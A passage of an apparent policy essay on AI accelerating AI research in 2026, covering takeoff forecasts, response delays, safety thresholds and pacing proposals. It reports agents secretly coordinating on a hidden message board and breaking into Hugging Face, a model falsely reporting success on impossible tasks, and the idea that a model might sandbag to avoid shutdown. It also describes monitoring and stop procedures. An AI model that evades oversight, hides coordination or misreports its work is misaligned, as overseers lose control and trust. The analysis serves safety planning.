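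Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped engineers up at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which is equivalent to 9% growth per point compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true average even further below 15%.

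But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and one of those colleagues, Parker Whitfill, called the calculation "very loose". They listed several ways an acceleration might fade, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

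### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which gives another way to judge how strong the loop is. Cotra estimates that this took about ten times the usual research labour. Her estimate assumes that computing for both training and experiments grew at its usual rate, that labour and experimental computing matter about equally (so the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour), and that faster research uses up good ideas faster.

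A simplified example shows how strong the last effect can be. Suppose that software, labour and experimental computing all normally triple each year, and that the growth in labour and computing exactly makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Doubling the pace of software progress takes 4 times the normal labour at first. After six months, software is at about 1.7 times its normal level, and further progress is 1.7 times as hard. Keeping up the doubled pace then takes (2 × 1.7)², or about 12 times the normal labour, and after a year it takes 36 times. So even if progress only holds steady at twice the old pace, AI's contribution could be growing very quickly.

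The estimate also depends heavily on how much labour contributes to research. If labour counted for a third of research effort instead of half, doubling the pace of software progress would at first take 8 times as much labour instead of 4.

Ten times the labour differs from ten times the staff, because ten people get in each other's way and can't always divide up a problem. Cotra compares Anthropic's researchers to people who live through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up the company's research this much.

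The more alarming part of Cotra's argument is that the speed-up could compound. Faster researchers build better AI, which makes them faster still, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it much more likely that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderately more likely that progress will keep accelerating after that.

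His reason is that METR's findings support some links in the loop more than others. A moderate rise in capability recently produced a large rise in research labour, so that link is stronger than he had thought. It is much less clear whether more labour keeps producing more progress with the same number of chips.

### What could slow it down

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI produces ten times as many ideas and the supply of chips stays the same, most of the ideas will have to be tested later or on a smaller scale. Better researchers would choose experiments more carefully, but it is unclear how far that can replace computing. An attempt to estimate this from past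 data was inconclusive.

Running the AI researchers takes chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests the company finds these models very valuable, but the share can't keep growing this fast for long, because once it passes 1%, another 100-fold increase would take it past 100%.

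Some improvements also work only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is software efficiency and *T* is the amount of computing used for training. If both are 10, capability is 100. If AI then raises *A* to 1,000 while *T* stays at 10, capability is still 100, because the developer doesn't have enough chips to benefit from the better methods. The limit is probably less strict in practice, but there is good evidence that many past improvements helped large models more than small ones.

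Other steps take a fixed amount of time. Suppose each new model needs three months of research and coding, followed by a one-month training run that nobody can shorten. However much AI speeds up the research and coding, a new model still takes at least a month, so the pace can rise at most fourfold. This is another case of Amdahl's law, which applies to any step that AI can't speed up, including safety tests and human approval. Developers can partly avoid the limit by improving an existing model instead of starting a new one.

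Data may be another constraint. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Better filtering of training text may give only a one-time gain. AI might help more with the exercises developers use later in training, since it can write new ones.

Together, these limits could make AI progress follow an S-curve, as new technologies often do. Progress starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again as it approaches a limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI research might go through such "growth spurts". For example, if the code that runs a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's possible performance, improving the code can at most double performance. Or suppose a training run has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that stage comes to need a thousand times less computing, the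 whole run will still need about half as much as before.

The S-shape is a good reason to doubt that any acceleration will last forever, but it doesn't show where the curve levels off. The top could be far above human ability, and a new method can start another curve. People in the steep middle part also can't easily distinguish it from the start of an intelligence explosion, and would have to respond to both in much the same way.

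More capable AI brings in more revenue, which could ease some of these constraints by paying for chips and data, although new data centres take longer to build than new software. But politics could make the constraints worse. At least 20 American data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

In November, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, Lorica reports. This is the most direct evidence because METR had access to the company's internal data and forecasts. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the published version. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

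Davidson takes the doubled pace as proof that the strongest claims about bottlenecks are wrong. Some economists expected a shortage of computing power to cancel out most of the benefit of extra labour from the start, and it evidently did not. Davidson still thinks a shortage could begin to matter somewhat later, which he had always considered more likely. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic bought much more computing power for research, the evidence is weaker than Davidson suggests, because the company would have been adding the input that was supposed to run short.

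### Can AI choose its own direction?

A more basic doubt is whether the loop could run without people. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent gains have come mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers let a model attempt many such tasks and reinforce whatever led to a correct answer. This works well for code and mathematics, but progress there doesn't mean that models are improving at everything a researcher does.

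Salvaggio describes an experiment from summer 2026 that tested this. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the papers' human authors graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but failed at most of the rest. They made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that were obviously not working.

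He also questions the "self" in self-improvement. A laboratory's agents are mostly copies with the same training, so they tend to settle on the same ideas. He compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns to noise. To keep improving, the system needs variety and correction, which at present come from people.

This is a strong argument against expecting a laboratory to run without people soon, but a weaker one against expecting fast progress. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's pace doubled while people were still choosing the direction, and the calculation of what ten times the labour can do doesn't depend on AI having good taste of its own.

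Salvaggio's point also fits a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues call a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI would improve very quickly at tasks that are easy to check, including much of AI research, but only slowly at other work. That would ease worries about AI running governments and companies more than worries about hacking, which is among the easiest skills to check. The acceleration might also spread to other work if the AI discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples and developers applied it there.

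### Would there be a distinct moment?

Researchers call the rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI the "takeoff", and have long disagreed about how abrupt it would be. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, people will build and use one that is fairly good at it. He therefore expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even his gradual takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

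Yudkowsky expects more abrupt progress. He has compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where adding uranium changes little until each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly more than one other to split. The reaction then grows by itself, even though the last addition of uranium was no bigger than the earlier ones.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops a similar idea mathematically. It defines a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 they die away. The number can pass 1 at any level of capability, even before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1. So the crossing that matters most in theory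 might be invisible at the time, and a company could mistake an ordinary burst of progress for it.

If takeoff is gradual, people who are waiting for RSI get more time and more warnings, but there may be no distinct moment to wait for. AI does a little more of the research each month, and progress gets a little faster. Someone who promised to act "when RSI arrives" would have to choose a point in that gradual change, and could always find a reason to choose a later one. The argument over whether Anthropic's factor of about 2 counts as 2 is an early example.

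An abrupt takeoff would provide a clearer moment but be of little use as an alarm, because AI might already be several doublings further on by the time people recognised it. To help, a threshold would have to come well before RSI, when there might be little evidence to show the public or a legislature why it was necessary.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the warnings from a gradual takeoff would help much. A few years of impressive but manageable AI do little good if governments need longer than that to respond. A system would also have a reason to appear weaker than it is if it expected people to shut it down once they knew how capable it was.

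So far, events inside AI companies look more like Christiano's picture. AI took over coding before it could choose research directions, and progress appears to have sped up well before full automation. But the economic signs he expected are mostly missing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If AI speeds up AI research long before it changes the rest of the economy, a takeoff that looks gradual inside AI companies could look abrupt to everyone else.

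Progress can also start gradually and become fast without any sudden change. In the example where each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the first takes 6 months and the eighth takes about 5 weeks.

### When might AI do all the research?

Recent forecasts of full or nearly full automation range from early 2027 to the early 2030s.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would happen | When |
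|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa, METR | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI could build its own successor without people | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd, writer on AI and careers | November 2026 | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | "Plausibly" by the end of 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | "A couple of months away" |

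Kwa's date, from METR's *Notes*, comes from a deliberately simple model with eight parameters. It is the oldest forecast here, made before Anthropic announced Mythos. Todd's date comes from extending the trend in Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead most of it by the middle of 2027. This assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, but the evidence on research judgment suggests they will be harder. Patel expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier.

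METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced many of the November forecasters, so their forecasts are not independent. The forecasts also describe slightly different events. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do at the same cost as people from research that it actually does. A company might keep its researchers for some time after AI could replace them, because of regulation or because organisations are slow to change. Clark's and Patel's forecasts could therefore come true without any visible change.

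Forecasters have tended to be too cautious about the pace. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. It measured progress by the growth of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with software efficiency. The typical expert said 20% and the typical superforecaster 8%. About a year later, METR judged that one leading company was already progressing roughly twice as fast as before. A doubling at one company is well short of what the forecasters were asked about, but it happened more than two years before the deadline.

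Anyone who plans to act once AI does all the research should therefore be ready by 2027, even if that point turns out to come closer to 2032.

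## How long does a response take, and does it fit in the time left?

Waiting for recursive self-improvement before acting works only if the whole response can be completed while intervention is still possible. People have to measure how far AI has come, decide what to do, and then do it.

An early-warning threshold gives people more time to respond, because they can start before AI reaches the dangerous level. Suppose measuring takes 16 weeks, deciding takes 4 and acting takes 2, which is 22 weeks in total. If people have 10 weeks once AI reaches the dangerous level, and only start then, they finish 12 weeks too late. If they start at an early-warning threshold that AI passes 13 weeks earlier, they have 23 weeks and finish with one week to spare.

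Companies set their thresholds by capability, not date, so this lead shrinks as progress speeds up. A margin that takes 26 weeks to cross at the old pace takes 13 weeks at twice the pace and about 5 at five times the pace. To keep a 13-week lead at five times the pace, a company would need a margin worth 65 weeks of progress at the old pace. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Faster progress is another reason, because a margin that was wide enough last year may be too narrow now.

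### How long the steps have taken

The 16-week figure for measuring is based on a real case. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the models it had on 15 July. METR's review of the report appeared on 5 November, about 16 weeks after the July date. At the doubled pace METR estimated, those 16 weeks brought about as much progress as 32 weeks had before. By the time outsiders learned that the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, Anthropic already had newer models.

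Other outside assessments have taken almost as long. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out nine weeks after its assessment period ended. The company finds out sooner. Anthropic had an estimate by August at the latest, though Mowshowitz thought even a one-month lag had become a long time. A government that relies on outside reviews would therefore start responding months later than a company that acts on its own data.

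| What took time in 2026 | Weeks (rounded) | Equivalent at twice the old pace | Equivalent at five times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reports on its 15 July models | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| METR's review of that report appears, counted from 15 July | 16 | 32 | 80 |
| METR publishes its Frontier Risk Report after the assessment period | 9 | 18 | 45 |
| OpenAI investigates its agents after staff first notice unauthorised activity | 7 | 14 | 35 |
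| OpenAI confirms its suspicion that Astra is "Critical" for hacking | 3.5 | 7 | 17.5 |

The last two columns are conversions, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies only to Anthropic.

In the Hugging Face incident, most of OpenAI's delay came from teams not sharing information with each other. The leaders who handled the server failure in early July did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in late May, so OpenAI restarted the tests and did not investigate properly until 19 July. OpenAI later found that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

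Gaps in safeguards can last even longer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

OpenAI decided much faster about Astra. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it tested the model over a few days and concluded "last night" that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking skill. It then tightened security without waiting to confirm the rating, which took three and a half weeks. A rule that applies when a company can't rule out a danger lets the company respond without first taking the time to prove that the danger is real.

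Stopping a run can be faster still. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says OpenAI can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. The whole process, from detection to stop, should take about an hour.

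But an hour is realistic only for an event that a monitor can detect, such as an agent reaching the internet. A doubling in the pace of AI research would not show up as a single event. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the speedup, and was still unsure of the figure. So for recursive self-improvement, measuring the change and deciding what to do are likely to take far longer than switching anything off.

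### A test with the delay built in

OpenAI's speed test for its "Critical" threshold adds a delay, because the fast pace has to last several months. If a new generation arrives every 4 weeks and "several months" means three, OpenAI would have about three generations of models before it met the test. At the 2024 pace, three generations would have taken about 60 weeks.

That assumes the pace stays constant. If the first generation took 4 weeks and each later one took 0.8 times as long as the last, almost five would fit into the same three months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* takes "several" months to mean six and estimates that about three years of progress would happen before the test was met. Five times six months is 30 months, so two and a half years is closer, but the objection holds with either figure.

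OpenAI has a reason to require several months of fast progress, since a single fast generation might come from luck or a new data centre, and a company that halted for every burst of progress would halt too often. However, the months spent making sure leave less time to intervene. OpenAI's other test, a superhuman research agent, could be met sooner and with no waiting period, if OpenAI's leaders agreed on what counts as superhuman.

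### Will people act on an alarm?

Even people who have the evidence may hesitate. Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

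Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. People leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. He argues that no event will play this role for AGI, because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". If a computer wins at chess or Go, someone can reply that the game was easier than people had thought.

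Yudkowsky also doubts that experts will see AGI coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. When well-known AI researchers at a conference agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

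In a reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, accepts that embarrassment makes people slower to act but doubts that they need an alarm. People often ignore real alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks people usually respond to danger gradually, through "accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", with each person choosing when to act. A few who are willing to look foolish early on help this process.

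Grace's reply fits 2026 better than Yudkowsky's essay does. Alarm about AI research has grown with the evidence, without any single event that everyone accepted as decisive. But the dispute about whether Anthropic's pace had doubled is very close to what Yudkowsky predicted, because METR found plenty of evidence of a speedup and people argued over its size. For someone who plans to wait, the decision may never come if Yudkowsky is right, and may come too slowly if Grace is right. Grace admits that the usual process does not look obviously good enough for this problem.

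One of the essay's readers suggested rehearsing a response to some fairly arbitrary advance in AI. The reader argued that people leave when a fire alarm rings partly because schools drilled them as children. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works a little like this. An alert stops the activity unless staff can show that it is false, so they do not have to persuade anyone that it is real.

Most company-level decisions have no such rule. When Stelling and colleagues compared twelve safety frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the frameworks scored between 8% and 34%. Most used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Several companies have revised their frameworks since then, but a committee that has to work out its own powers during an emergency will still use up some of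 the time left to respond.

### What the incidents of 2026 prompted

Many people hope that an early incident will persuade the world where arguments have failed. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* calls such an incident, for example an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, a "warning shot". It reserves "fire alarm" for a widely accepted sign that AGI is near. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", so what followed the attack is a fair test of this hope.

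OpenAI reacted quickly. It paused some of its training, started to revise its Preparedness Framework, and greatly expanded the monitoring of its models. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the models being monitored.

It was less clear whether OpenAI had crossed its own threshold. Within days of the disclosure, several safety experts told Fortune that the attack seemed to put OpenAI's models at the "Critical" level, where the company had pledged to pause development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). OpenAI later gave that rating only to Astra, which had not carried out the attack.

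OpenAI kept working to automate AI research after the incident. In September, it announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "making strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Governments moved more slowly. By early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, they had produced an appeal, some voluntary commitments and a bill that had not passed. It is hard to tell how much of this the incident caused. OpenAI's November proposal for successive thresholds was also unfinished. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis on ai-today.org, notes that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI did not specify the level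 required or how to pass the check.

The warning shot did prompt action, mostly by the company responsible and mostly to prevent a repeat of the same accident. That is useful because better monitoring may catch other problems too. But it is weak support for waiting, because at twice the old pace, four and a half months bring as much progress as nine months did before, and nobody had yet made a binding rule about recursive self-improvement. Relying on warning shots also requires early incidents to be both visible and survivable, and a more capable group of agents might have hidden its message board better.

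### Choosing a trigger under uncertainty

Nobody can wait for certainty, so the choice of trigger depends on probabilities and costs. If a response would prevent a catastrophe, it is worth making when

probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > cost of acting

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a pause would cause a loss of 10. If the pause is certain to prevent the catastrophe, it is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. If the pause has only a 50% chance of preventing it, the probability has to be above 2%. Measures that cause smaller losses are worthwhile at lower probabilities, so a company might add monitoring at one probability and halt at a higher one.

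False alarms belong in the calculation too. Imagine 100 situations in which AI progress has sped up, 5 of which would end in catastrophe if nobody acted. An early trigger is met in all 5 and also in 40 harmless ones. A late trigger is met in the same 5 and in only 5 harmless ones. Acting early prevents 4 of the 5 catastrophes, but acting late prevents only 1, because little time remains. (All these numbers are invented.)

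| | Early trigger | Late trigger | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms among them | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Catastrophes that still happen | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost of pauses, at 10 each | 450 | 100 | 0 |
| Cost of catastrophes, at 1,000 each | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Total cost | 1,450 | 4,100 | 5,000 |

The early trigger is much better here, even though 40 of its 45 alarms are false. Its extra pauses add 350 in losses, but it prevents three more catastrophes, so it is better as long as each catastrophe causes a loss of more than about 117, or roughly 12 times the loss from a pause. For anything like a loss of human control, the ratio would be far higher.

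False alarms do further damage if they make people stop believing later alarms. If developers obeyed only a quarter of the early alarms, they would prevent just one catastrophe, and the total loss would be about 4,110, slightly worse than with the late trigger. People who want early triggers therefore have a strong reason to make them less burdensome to obey and to explain beforehand that most alarms will be false.

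The formula can't settle the disagreement by itself. Someone who thinks the probability is one in a million will reject pauses that someone who says 10% considers urgent. A pause could also increase the danger if careless rivals used the time to catch up. But people have to reveal their assumptions to use the formula. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies state the greatest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and scored all twelve companies below 25% on this.

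### Triggers that could come earlier

Partial automation is the closest alternative to recursive self-improvement as a threshold. Anthropic already estimates how much of its research Claude leads, so a company could promise to act when that share reaches, say, 50%. On Todd's extrapolation, that would give about six months of warning before Claude did nearly all of the work. But the estimated share comes from the company's own ratings, and a laboratory could lower it by dividing up tasks differently.

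The critique of OpenAI's red line suggests a trigger that outsiders could measure. OpenAI would halt when METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, reaches two months. That is about as long as a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading AI conference. In May 2026 the critique estimated, with some hope, that models would reach this threshold in two years. But METR has few tasks even a few weeks long, so it would first have to build a test with much longer tasks.

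**Dangerous capabilities**, such as skill at hacking, are already triggers in most safety frameworks, and a company can sometimes test for them in days, as OpenAI did with Astra. These triggers cover the dangers that arise before AI can do research alone, but they would miss a system that was speeding up AI development without yet being good at anything harmful.

**Training compute** takes almost no time to measure, because a developer knows how much computing a run will use before it starts, so a regulator could act before the model exists. But software efficiency has been growing about threefold a year. After two years, a developer could reach the same capability with about a ninth of the computing and stay below a compute limit. The more AI speeds up software research, the sooner the limit would need lowering.

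A related proposal, by Lifland and colleagues, would cap the computing power used for research into more capable AI and require a delay before a developer uses a new model for AI research. A 16-week delay would give a review as slow as METR's time to finish before the model helped build its successor.

**Loss of human understanding** is the least familiar trigger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too advanced for experts to understand. It quotes an Anthropic employee who, on bad days, has "no idea what I've been up to anymore" and an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code rose.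 They also point out that Anthropic's rating of Claude as leading a task requires a person to supervise and approve the work, but not to understand it.

Their audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work that matters, such as a change to the training method or a finished experiment.
2. The people responsible explain it without help from AI. Between them, they must thoroughly understand its design and how it behaves, and be familiar with its main results.
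3. If they fail, they stop developing it, along with any release that depends on it, until they can pass.
4. If a team fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw earlier releases.

Auditors could check a random sample instead of everything. If staff don't understand 10% of the work, auditors who examine 20 randomly chosen pieces have an 88% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²⁰). If staff don't understand 5%, the chance is 64%.

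This trigger addresses the loss of control more directly than a speed test, and it could apply now. It would also make the 2024 red line on human approval somewhat more specific. But a team could pass every audit and still train a model with dangerous aims, because Bodkin and colleagues don't ask staff to explain why a model behaves as it does. They leave this out because nobody in the field can do it reliably. A developer that stopped to study each change would also fall behind one that didn't, so companies have little reason to adopt the audits unless their competitors do too.

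### Could AI do the safety work in time?

If AI can speed up research into more capable AI, it might speed up safety research too. A 10-week window would be much more useful if AI systems could do two years of safety work in it. Fortune reports that some people expect recursive self-improvement to produce a breakthrough of this kind.

There is some evidence for the idea. In Anthropic's April experiment, a team of Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on a well-defined safety problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a broader test of automated researchers on ten known kinds of misaligned behaviour. The test compared them with 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the failure concerned. But it covered only problems that public benchmarks or automated tools can measure,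 and did not check whether the improvements lasted through extensive further training.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) explain why this success may not extend to the most important decision. They imagine a chain in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. At every step, someone has to assess overall safety by estimating how likely it is that the new model is secretly pursuing aims of its own. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research are honest.

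Their argument begins by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts can agree on whether an answer to a crisp task is right, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks lack that agreement, and people judge some of them badly in systematic ways. Capabilities research can rely largely on benchmarks, but safety researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to test something else, such as honesty in ordinary conversations, and judge how much it reveals about the dangerous case.

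Human researchers make mistakes in these judgments too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find, partly because developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts at impossible coding tasks.

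The evidence may also be weaker than it looks when AI researchers share the same training and assumptions. Suppose people initially think a new model is equally likely to be safe or secretly hostile. Ten studies then find it safe, and each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is hostile. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is hostile. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being false, and that they provide no evidence if it is. The chance that the model is hostile is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or roughly 5%, which is about fifty times as high even though no individual study contains an error.

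A developer that wrongly judges a superhuman model to be safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. Physicists, for example, believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up.

This argument is convincing about the final judgment but does not apply to all automated safety work. AI can look for weak points in a sandbox, monitor other agents or repair a known fault, and people can check most of the results. This work could shorten the time to act, and might lengthen the window by making systems easier to contain. It would help much less with deciding whether to resume after a halt. If people have to do a fifth of the safety work at their old speed, AI can make the whole at most five times faster. Research into more capable AI could speed up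 further because it needs fewer of these human judgments.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways of teaching AI to do better. Developers could train it on easier tasks and find out when the skill carries over to harder ones, or break hard judgments into parts that people can check. Neither method yet works for combining evidence that shares hidden assumptions. The researchers also propose experiments, such as having one group of agents hide errors in a collection of research papers while people with AI assistance try to find them. Anyone hoping to rely on automated safety research during the window would need the results of such experiments before it opens.

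## What would it cost to act earlier, and could rivals agree to it?

The alternative to waiting for recursive self-improvement is to slow AI development while people still do much of the research. In 2026 people in the industry began to call this "pacing". It has drawbacks, and the companies that say they favour it also say they can't do much of it alone.

### The price of slowing down

A slowdown would delay whatever good AI does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI led to cures that prevented half of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 5 million more deaths.

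Those 5 million deaths are an enormous loss, but they amount to about 0.06% of the people now alive. Counting only the lives of people now alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. Someone who thinks the delay wouldn't lower that chance at all would count the 5 million deaths and no offsetting benefit.

A developer that slows down alone may also be overtaken by one that takes fewer precautions. And a slowdown could concentrate power. If a government decides who may train large models, it decides which companies can compete, and a freeze favours whoever is ahead when it starts.

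Acting earlier also risks a damaging false alarm. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei thinks a pause then made little sense, because the models couldn't act coherently in the world or do much to deceive or hack, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares it to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Had the pause gone ahead and produced nothing useful, fewer people would listen to a request for one now. But governments could have used the three years since the letter to learn how to check whether a developer has stopped training, which they still can't do.

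A pause could even make things worse when it ended. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. For example, factories might keep making chips during the pause, so developers would restart with far more computing power and progress would jump. Leicht prefers pacing, where people choose a speed and adjust it, but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

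### Is pacing the right remedy?

In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, break the case for pacing AI development into three questions: whether companies are close to fully automating AI research, whether that would be seriously risky, and whether slowing down is a good way to deal with the risk.

In judging how close recursive self-improvement is, Fist and Khan separate software engineering from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. AI's engineering ability is improving exponentially. They cite a doubling every seven months in the length of task that models can finish, and Anthropic puts the recent rate at every four months. The evidence on taste is thinner. Fist and Khan also thought it unclear how much automation was speeding up progress overall. METR's November estimate that the pace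 of progress at Anthropic had doubled has since weakened that doubt.

Fist and Khan think automated research could cause harm by bringing dangers forward and by leaving people with less oversight. If progress became fast enough, jumps as large as the one Mythos made in hacking might come every week or even every day. Software makers can use a new model to patch their programs before attackers get it, but protecting people against a new virus is much harder. Fist and Khan therefore worry most about fast progress in fields like biology, where attack may be easier than defence.

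Fist and Khan also worry about concentrated power, but unlike people who fear a licensing regime, they worry that it could result from not acting. Companies use their best models before the public does, and if progress were five times faster, a three-month head start would equal 15 months of progress at the old pace. A single company might gain a huge advantage in hacking, persuasion or wealth. Fist and Khan call this speculative for AI but point to the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala. Concentration of power is therefore a risk whether or not governments act early, and which risk is larger depends on who holds the power to slow development.

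They answer the third question by saying that it depends on how people do it. If pacing proves necessary, they propose that the government first identify the particular kinds of automated research that are severely risky, using carefully chosen thresholds. It would then give companies incentives to move staff and chips from that work to safety research, defences against misuse, or new applications of the AI they already have. This would delay fewer of AI's benefits, because a hospital, for example, can gain a lot from existing models it doesn't yet use. The institute's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* warns that a backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres, which would slow useful AI along with dangerous AI. It also acknowledges that "paced" research might still improve AI much faster than research does today.

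Fist and Khan would have the United States start preparing now, with seven goals:

1. Let the government see how far companies have automated AI research.
2. Build up the government's ability to understand and respond to it.
3. Plan for the risks in a way that speeds up defensive and commercial uses of AI.
4. Develop technology for verifying what AI developers are doing.
5. Make society more resilient to misuse and accidents.
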